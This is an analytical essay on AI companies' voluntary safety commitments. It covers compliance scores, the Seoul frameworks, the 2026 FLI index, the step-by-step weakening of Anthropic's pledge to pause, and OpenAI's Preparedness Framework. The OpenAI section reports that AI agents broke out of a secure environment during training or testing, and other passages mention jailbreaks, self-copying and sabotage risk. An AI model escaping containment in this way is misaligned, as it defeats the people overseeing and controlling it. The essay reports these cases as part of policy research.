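| Label AI-generated images and audio | "robust"; "within scope"; "introduced after the watermarking system is developed"; an exemption for content "readily distinguishable from reality"; "as appropriate" | 5 | 84% |
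| Report publicly on models | "significant" releases "within scope"; "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose"; "significant limitations" | 3 | 64% |
| Share information about risks | "work toward"; "can facilitate"; "as appropriate" | 3 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | "models in scope"; "robust"; "appropriately secure" | 3 | 17% |
| Red-team models | "major public releases" of models "within scope"; "significant attention" | 2 | 35% |
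| Reward outsiders who report flaws | "systems within scope" | 1 | 34% |
| Research risks to society | "commit generally" | 1 | 55% |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | none | 0 | 35% |

The four commitments with three or more qualifying phrases average 54.5%, and the four with fewer average about 40%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were less likely to keep commitments with more qualifying phrases. Most of the difference comes from the commitment to label content. Without it, the more qualified group averages 45%, which is too close to 40% to support a conclusion from so few commitments. Other readers might also count the phrases differently.

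The count weights all qualifying phrases equally, although some weaken a promise much more than others. The exemption for content that nobody would mistake for reality, such as an AI assistant's default voice, removes a duty that would have achieved little. "Appropriately secure" lets the company decide how much security is enough. The last commitment has no qualifying phrases, but a company can meet it by supporting almost any useful project.

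Comparing individual items within the same commitment is more informative. The next table uses Wang and colleagues' item scores and again leaves out Palantir's default marks for security.

| What the company promised | Qualifying words for this item | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about risks with other companies | "work toward" | 9 of 16 |
| Share information about risks with governments | "work toward" | 2 of 16 |
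| Report what a model can do | none | 16 of 16 |
| Report the results of adversarial testing | none | 5 of 16 |
| Report safety evaluations | "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose" | 5 of 16 |
| Keep weights in a secure environment | "appropriately secure" | 4 of 16 |
| Limit access to weights to staff who need it | none | 3 of 16 |

The words "work toward" qualify two items with very different results. Nine companies shared information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the government access to their models for testing. The escape clause for safety evaluations also seems to make no difference, since companies reported those evaluations just as rarely as the results of adversarial testing, which had no such clause.

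A company's incentives to keep a promise explain these results better than the promise's wording does. Publishing a model's abilities helps the company sell it, while publishing the results of attacks on the model may embarrass the company or help future attackers. The pattern fits Downs and colleagues' warning that high compliance may only show that a promise was easy to keep.

This comparison can't settle whether wording matters, partly because the scoring method removed much of the vagueness in the commitments. Wang and colleagues replaced each vague phrase with a specific test and gave a company the point if it passed. Where they chose a lenient test, the vague wording led to a higher score.

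Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments a year after the first ones signed. He said the wording was so loose that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". Bug bounties are rewards for outsiders who find flaws. The programmes run by Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues later gave Microsoft full marks on the bug bounty commitment and Google and Meta half marks.

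Companies sometimes read a promise more generously than outsiders do. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing details of its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit on this commitment only for information beyond what was already public. The commitment's full text does not specify which reading is right. More precise wording would have made the dispute easier to resolve, though it might not have led Meta to share more.

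A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how well a company did the work. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. Yet Transformer, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the company had rushed GPT-4o's internal testing into a single week and that, according to a whistleblower, staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues scored a later model, but a rushed test could still satisfy the White House text.

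Secrecy could also explain the pattern in both tables. The lowest scores are for security and dealings with governments, which companies have good reasons to keep private. If companies had kept all their security promises but said nothing about it, the scores would be much the same.

Few of the eight commitments were very hard to keep, since joining a forum or describing a model's limits rarely delays a launch. The commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 were more demanding.

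### A plain promise with a deadline

The Seoul companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which took place in France in February 2025. This part of the Seoul text was unusually plain because it named a document and a deadline, so anyone could check whether a company had published something.

Many companies still missed the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, reported that month that ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

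Some companies published their frameworks late. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then. Six others had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the original 16 signatories, which included IBM and Samsung, ten had a framework and four had nothing. In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no published framework.

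Plain wording therefore did not ensure that companies kept this promise, but it made Mistral's failure to publish a framework hard to dispute. If the companies had agreed only to "work toward" a framework, outsiders could not confidently say that Mistral had broken its word.

The promise was much less exact about what a framework had to contain. The Midas Project found that the thresholds in every company's policy, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, were vague and incomplete. A company could meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little, so a count of published frameworks gives too favourable a picture.

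### What the 2026 grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index assesses whether these frameworks exist and how good they are. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. No company scored above a C+ overall.

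| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | B- |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | C |
| Meta | yes | yes | C- |
| xAI | yes | yes | D |
| Z.ai | yes | no | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | D- |
| Mistral | yes | no | F |
| DeepSeek | no | no | F |

These grades do not show which companies kept their promises. Z.ai promised a framework and never published it, while Alibaba Cloud promised nothing, yet both received a D-. Mistral, which also promised a framework and never published it, received the same F as DeepSeek, which promised nothing. Reviewers graded Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher because both companies had dedicated safety teams. That is reasonable in a safety assessment, but it means the index can't be used to compare the reliability of firm and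 qualified promises.

More relevantly, the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

These four companies also received the four highest grades for their frameworks. A company can only weaken a pledge it has made, and four of the other five had published no framework that could contain a pledge. Counting weakened pledges would therefore make the companies that promised least look the most dependable.

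The finding also complicates the idea that a qualifying clause predicts failure. Where a company replaced a plain pledge to pause with one that depended on its rivals, adding the competitor clause was itself the weakening, so the clause gave no advance warning of it. A study of only the latest version of each framework would miss the earlier pledge and class the promise as qualified from the start.

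The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The index's 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer.

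Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It argued that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection has some merit for grades that depend on how a company controls its own products, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised.

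The institute's leanings probably affect the grades more than they affect the finding about pauses. A reviewer who worries less about AI might well give Anthropic's framework an A or Mistral a D. But anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework to see whether a company has removed a pledge or added a condition, though people may disagree about whether the change was justified.

It is much harder to find out whether companies follow their published frameworks. According to the institute, Anthropic and Meta say most measures in theirs are fully in operation, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still putting theirs into practice. The institute says it cannot verify such claims and has to assume official reports are true.

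An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites one study as evidence that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. In that study, companies did best on labelling content and worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues' scores were also highest for labelling and lowest for protecting weights, so the update is probably repeating their result rather than confirming it independently.

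## What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not protect them in time, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. This is the best documented of the weakened pledges behind the 2026 index's verdict, because Anthropic published every version of the policy and a log of the changes. As far as anyone outside the company knows, Anthropic never had to pause because of the promise.

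### The promise in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess would be ASL-1. Anthropic put its own models in ASL-2, the level for early signs of dangerous abilities. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

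Each higher level required stronger protection. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make the model's weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal, and expensive even for governments to steal. It could release the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to misuse it.

Anthropic wrote that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause" training, or delay releases, whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them. Elsewhere in the document, it explicitly committed to pausing training before a model's abilities outstripped the security measures in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

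Anthropic's rules called for testing a model each time its "effective compute", roughly the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the level it was worried about. If the dangerous level was 6 units, the threshold would be 1. A model tested at 0.9 units would fall just under the threshold and be tested again at 3.6, still well below 6.

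If a model triggered the warning test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company could write a better test, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place.

The policy had one escape clause, under which Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening" of the restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible. These conditions would have made the clause burdensome to use, as Rosendorff and Milner recommend for trade agreements.

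Ordinary competition did not count as an emergency. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic added that a rival's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable" for Anthropic's own to be dangerous.

An amendment clause also let the board change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental".

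In its public announcement, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, but did not mention the emergency exception. It used almost the same words for the British government in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. In the announcement, however, Anthropic did describe the commitments as a "current best guess" that would almost certainly need correcting.

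### A wider exception in 2024

The second version took effect in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Under this version, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

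Other changes gave Anthropic more discretion. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Temporary measures might therefore replace a pause, and Anthropic would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The escape clause changed most. Under the new wording, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, adds in his critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rival's conduct had to pose a serious risk to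 the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, he writes.

This was a competitor clause, based on the kind of reasoning that Anthropic had rejected in its 2023 footnote. The first version required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, whereas one careless commercial rival could be enough under the second. Williams and Freund note that the clause was in a footnote, while the commitment not to train or deploy was in the opening sentence.

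Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had missed a few of the first version's exact requirements. According to its change log (Anthropic (2026)), it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had not explicitly designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold safety margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Anthropic explained that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but the company noticed and disclosed the lapses only because the old rules were precise.

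### Two changes before ASL-3 took effect

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In March 2025, it recorded its decision not to maintain this commitment, because dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. It still did some of the promised work by adding new thresholds that would require more than ASL-3 protection.

The second change came on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Under this scope definition, Anthropic still had to protect its weights from outside criminals, but no longer had to protect them from theft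 by a skilled employee acting alone.

Anthropic reasoned that ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. It argued that these people were more likely to get past a model's safeguards with a jailbreak that worked on every question than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. The argument is reasonable for weapons made by amateurs, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 and 2024, and accepted it only when the standard was about to apply. Anthropic did not say whether its security would have met the earlier wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether it corrected a badly written standard or lowered one it was going to miss. Mowshowitz, without naming a particular change, writes that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

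Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version with the amended footnote, still opens with the same public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate measures.

### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the sentence that committed it to pausing. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

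| Part of version 3.0 | Example | How far it binds Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that do not depend on rivals | Keep the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, or better ones | Anthropic promises the measures but does not guarantee that they will always work |
| Recommendations for the industry | Security able to keep model weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic will argue for them, and follow them only in certain competitive conditions |
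| Goals in a public Roadmap | Start ambitious research into better security | "Not hard commitments", but Anthropic will publish its progress |

Anthropic withdrew promises about future models but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not remove any safeguard already in use. Under the old policy, it started from a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep even the promises that do not depend on rivals.

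### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix to version 3.0 names two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and release. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

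Third, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything.

The table shows how the three main versions apply to a model whose safeguards are not ready. In the first four rows, the model can do or greatly speed up the work of top AI researchers, which is what "highly capable" means in version 3.0.

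| Situation | 2023 | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | pause | pause, or interim measures | delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | pause | pause, or interim measures | delay until Anthropic matches them |
| One close rival is careful and another is dangerously careless | pause | may lower its safeguards | no promise to delay |
| A rogue state is about to cause a catastrophe that AI could help prevent | may loosen the rules after consulting governments | may lower its safeguards | no promise to delay |
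| The model helps experts make new biological weapons but is not "highly capable", and no rival is close | pause | pause, or interim measures | no promise to delay, but must apply at least ASL-3 protections |

The third row is probably the most realistic, since several companies compete at the frontier and their safety work varies widely. One careless competitor is enough to remove the duty to delay, even if the others are careful. The last row shows a narrower scope, because a model can be dangerous in one field without being able to replace AI researchers.

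Version 3.0 also changes what Anthropic must do when it is uncertain. In 2024 Anthropic promised to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3.0, it must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about competitors, who keep much of that information secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough and will have to use its "best judgment", so it may go ahead in an uncertain case without violating the policy.

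### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report must explain how dangerous the models are, how well the safeguards work and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risk. The company must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If that comparison is a major reason for deciding to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

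Outside review is much more limited. Anthropic says it will "work toward" having experts publish comments on every report, but it has to arrange this only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the trust decides whether the public version omits too much. When Anthropic introduced the rule, none of its models required a review.

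The Roadmap is a list of dated goals for safety work. Anthropic will strive not to weaken a goal merely because the company is going to miss it. The early record is good. By April 2026 the company had started its planned security research projects and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months before the target date. The goal was for the system to match or outperform all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and the company had expressed only "moderate confidence" of reaching it.

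Anthropic's success on the Roadmap is some evidence that a company won't ignore everything it labels a goal, although Anthropic chose the goals and judged for itself whether it had met them. It is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have treated a promise to pause, because building a better testing system helps the company release models, whereas a pause stops it from releasing them.

### Four revisions in five months

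Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1 it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, as every developer is. The latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, instead states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the appendix does not require it. Anthropic would act contrary to this statement only if it failed to consider pausing.

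Version 3.2 strengthened outside review by letting the trust request a review and veto the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4 narrowed an internal check. Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. The rest see a version with minimal deletions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. It also agreed to disclose each deletion from the public version.

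Revisions to the definition of "highly capable" models are the least noticeable but may matter most, because the promises to delay a model and the automatic duty to arrange an outside review apply only to those models. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, a model could qualify if AI had made progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much.

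Suppose AI progress once peaked at 10 units a year and would have slowed to 5 this year without help from AI, but with that help it stays at 10. Progress is twice what it would otherwise have been, so the model could have met the test in version 3.1. It fails the test in version 3.4, which requires 20 units. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. The distinction is sensible, but it means AI could account for half of the field's progress before any promise to delay took effect.

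Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that safety depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research and influence the rest. Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

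The company also gave practical reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would convince governments and competitors that the danger was real, but Anthropic (2026) reported a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

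Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

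Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at length. Mowshowitz summarises his view as a general objection to binding promises about a technology nobody understands well, because a company may choose the wrong promises and regret them. Williams and Freund report a more specific argument about incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. If the evidence was evenly balanced and one answer cost the company six months of sales, its staff would be under pressure to find the other answer more convincing, and the public would get a misleading picture of the danger.

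On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

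Karnofsky's supporters can cite this as an example of a company struggling to judge its own model when the answer could hurt its business. Critics can reply that Anthropic changed its commitment just as it was about to apply. The argument about incentives is also incomplete, because Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic objects that no established organisations exist to review its Risk Reports, and that would also be a problem for outside decisions about thresholds. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them.

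The argument about competition depends on what a pause would achieve. Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem, but think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act. They also argue that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can work, it should press harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would require testing and limit how fast companies use AI to build more powerful AI.

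### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then came round to it. They describe three options that Anthropic had if it could not make a future model safe enough in time:

- **Keep the promise and pause.** Anthropic would fall behind other developers and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- **Keep the promise and use the escape clause.** Anthropic could go ahead, but would have a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.
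- **Drop the promise and explain why.** Anthropic could add other measures, such as Risk Reports, to make up for the loss.

They prefer the last because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment the company will not follow. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

But their objection to using the escape clause also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors. The new policy is an improvement because it requires Anthropic to publish that argument and get approval from the board and the trust, but Anthropic may still be tempted to understate the added risk.

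Their preference also depends on how likely a pause was. If there was no chance of one, Anthropic gave up nothing by dropping the promise and gained credit for candour. If there was even a one-in-five chance that embarrassment would have made the company stop, the promise constrained it somewhat, and publishing a Risk Report may not replace that. Williams and Freund acknowledge this drawback. They expect that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would provoke a much weaker public reaction than breaking a promise to pause, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return. They would have liked Anthropic to make more promises that do not depend on what competitors do, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

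### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it later, but complains that Anthropic had let people rely on it. He cites an online exchange about the original policy in which a critic objected that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing and dismissed such objections as "exceedingly lazy takes".

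Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never move. His original words fit that explanation, since the critic had asked about the conditions for a pause, not about amendments. But a reader who saw an employee defend the commitment so firmly was unlikely to conclude that the company might remove it.

Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, recalls its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. These claims rest on his memory of private conversations. Habryka also says that Karnofsky had always described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment, which suggests that people inside the company disagreed about what it meant.

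The most persuasive evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version. He wrote after the change that the company's tone, much of the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He denied that there had ever been a secret understanding that the promises were weak, and said the early versions were unclear about what a commitment meant in a document that everyone expected to change.

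Thomas also disclosed that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy after that, and at least the second still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy. The early discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to make the change, and Mowshowitz understands that the board approved it only shortly before its release. But those staff had more than a year's warning that Anthropic might drop the commitment, while the public had almost none.

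A careful reader could have known about the exceptions. The 2023 policy contained an amendment clause and an emergency exception, and by 2024 the competitor clause was in the footnotes. Someone who read only the opening page or the announcement would have missed them, and Anthropic benefited from the impression that the commitment had no exceptions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the company used the promises to recruit people worried about AI and to answer its opponents. Thomas accepted that the policy played some part in recruitment, though he thought earlier talk of not advancing the frontier of AI had mattered more.

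### Breach, escape clause or abandonment?

None of the evidence here shows that Anthropic trained or released a model when its policy clearly required a pause. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 before it was certain they were necessary, and says the policy led it to develop them. The late tests in 2024 were minor breaches of the policy.

Anthropic did not use its escape clause, which would have required it to identify a developer that had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while careless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It removed the commitment to pause in preparation for a future in which it might want the exception.

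The change is therefore best described as an openly announced abandonment of the commitment, made through the policy's amendment clause. Kaplan denied that it was "any kind of U-turn", and Anthropic presents the policy as a living document. But Karnofsky called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in version 3.0. The word "implied" understates the original commitment, since Anthropic had also made it directly in 2023.

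A stronger argument for calling it a breach rests on the first version's rules about amendments. Anthropic wrote there that it expected most updates to be incremental, and mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. Removing the pause was a substantial loosening, and there was no such emergency. On this reading, Anthropic broke its promise about how it would amend the policy. According to Mowshowitz, Thomas accepts that the 2023 text set a much higher bar for changes than the company later applied.

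That argument has two weaknesses. Stating an expectation is not the same as making a promise, and Anthropic had replaced the 2023 text long before 2026. But the second weakness should also worry anyone who relies on such a policy. The board could widen the exception in 2024, narrow the security standard in 2025 and remove the pause in 2026 by following the amendment procedure each time, so Anthropic ended up without the promise even though no single step had to break it.

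The competitor clause did give some warning. Anthropic never invoked it, but justified dropping the pause with much the same reasoning that lay behind the clause, that holding back does little good if others go ahead. A reader who took the footnote seriously in 2024 would have known to expect this argument, but not that Anthropic would make it before any rival had met the clause's condition.

### A pause without a promise

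On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic announced a pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

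Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. So a company can hold back a model without having promised to. People who expected Anthropic never to pause once the commitment was gone were too pessimistic.

But it is hard to say how much this pause cost Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading that month and rose by about 7% after the announcement. The company was also under heavy pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and a coalition of critics had just declared it not a safe developer. Mowshowitz had promised in his essay on version 3.0 to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Two days after the announcement, he still called the company's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier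 Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it decided that nobody could build AI safely. He has also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. The November pause is also voluntary. Unless one of the two conditions in the appendix applies, Anthropic can resume training in January without breaking its policy, even if the new safeguards aren't ready.

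## On what conditions would OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hold a model back?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all promised to hold back a model they cannot make safe enough, and all three allow themselves to consider what other developers do. OpenAI's promise has had the hardest test, because the company stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026, each time shortly after AI agents it was training or testing broke out of a secure environment.

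### How OpenAI's rule changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set an unusually plain rule for holding models back. OpenAI rated each model's risk, both with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting without human direction. Only a model rated "medium" or below with its safeguards in place could be deployed, and only one rated "high" or below could be developed further.

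Under OpenAI's framework, a model was high-risk if it could help someone with basic training in biology to make a biological weapon. If the model still gave that help after OpenAI had trained it to refuse, OpenAI could keep developing it but could not release it. The rule had no exception for competition. But OpenAI defined the risk levels and rated its own models, and it called the framework a "living document" whose thresholds were speculative.

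The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced the ratings with two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy models that reach High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Fortune (2025) noted that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. It reported that some experts praised the new version's clearer categories, while others were worried by the changes.

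The old rule also let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought its rating down to medium. The main difference is how the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2023 it planned to run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place and use the resulting risk rating. Since 2025 it has had to judge whether the risk is "sufficiently minimized", a vague standard. OpenAI did add a procedure for this judgement, in which it lists the ways a model could cause severe harm and chooses safeguards against each. Each safeguard must reach a required level of effectiveness, but OpenAI sets that level itself and describes its published examples as illustrations.

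If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The more natural reading is that these safeguards must be in place before work resumes, though the clause read alone would only require OpenAI to write them down. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

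OpenAI also redefined the thresholds, making some easier to reach and others harder. The table shows how the two versions treat some of the same abilities, before any safeguards.

| What the model can do | 2023 level | 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Help anyone at all, even without training, to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
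| Carry out AI research on its own, but no better or faster than people | Critical | High |
| Persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests | Critical | Not covered |

The second row turned out to matter most. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". That finding alone might not have been enough under the 2023 wording, which referred to flaws in all software. The change shows that companies sometimes tighten their frameworks as well as loosen them.

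### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2025 version also introduced a competitor clause, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another developer of advanced AI develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on these conditions:

- OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this.
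- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

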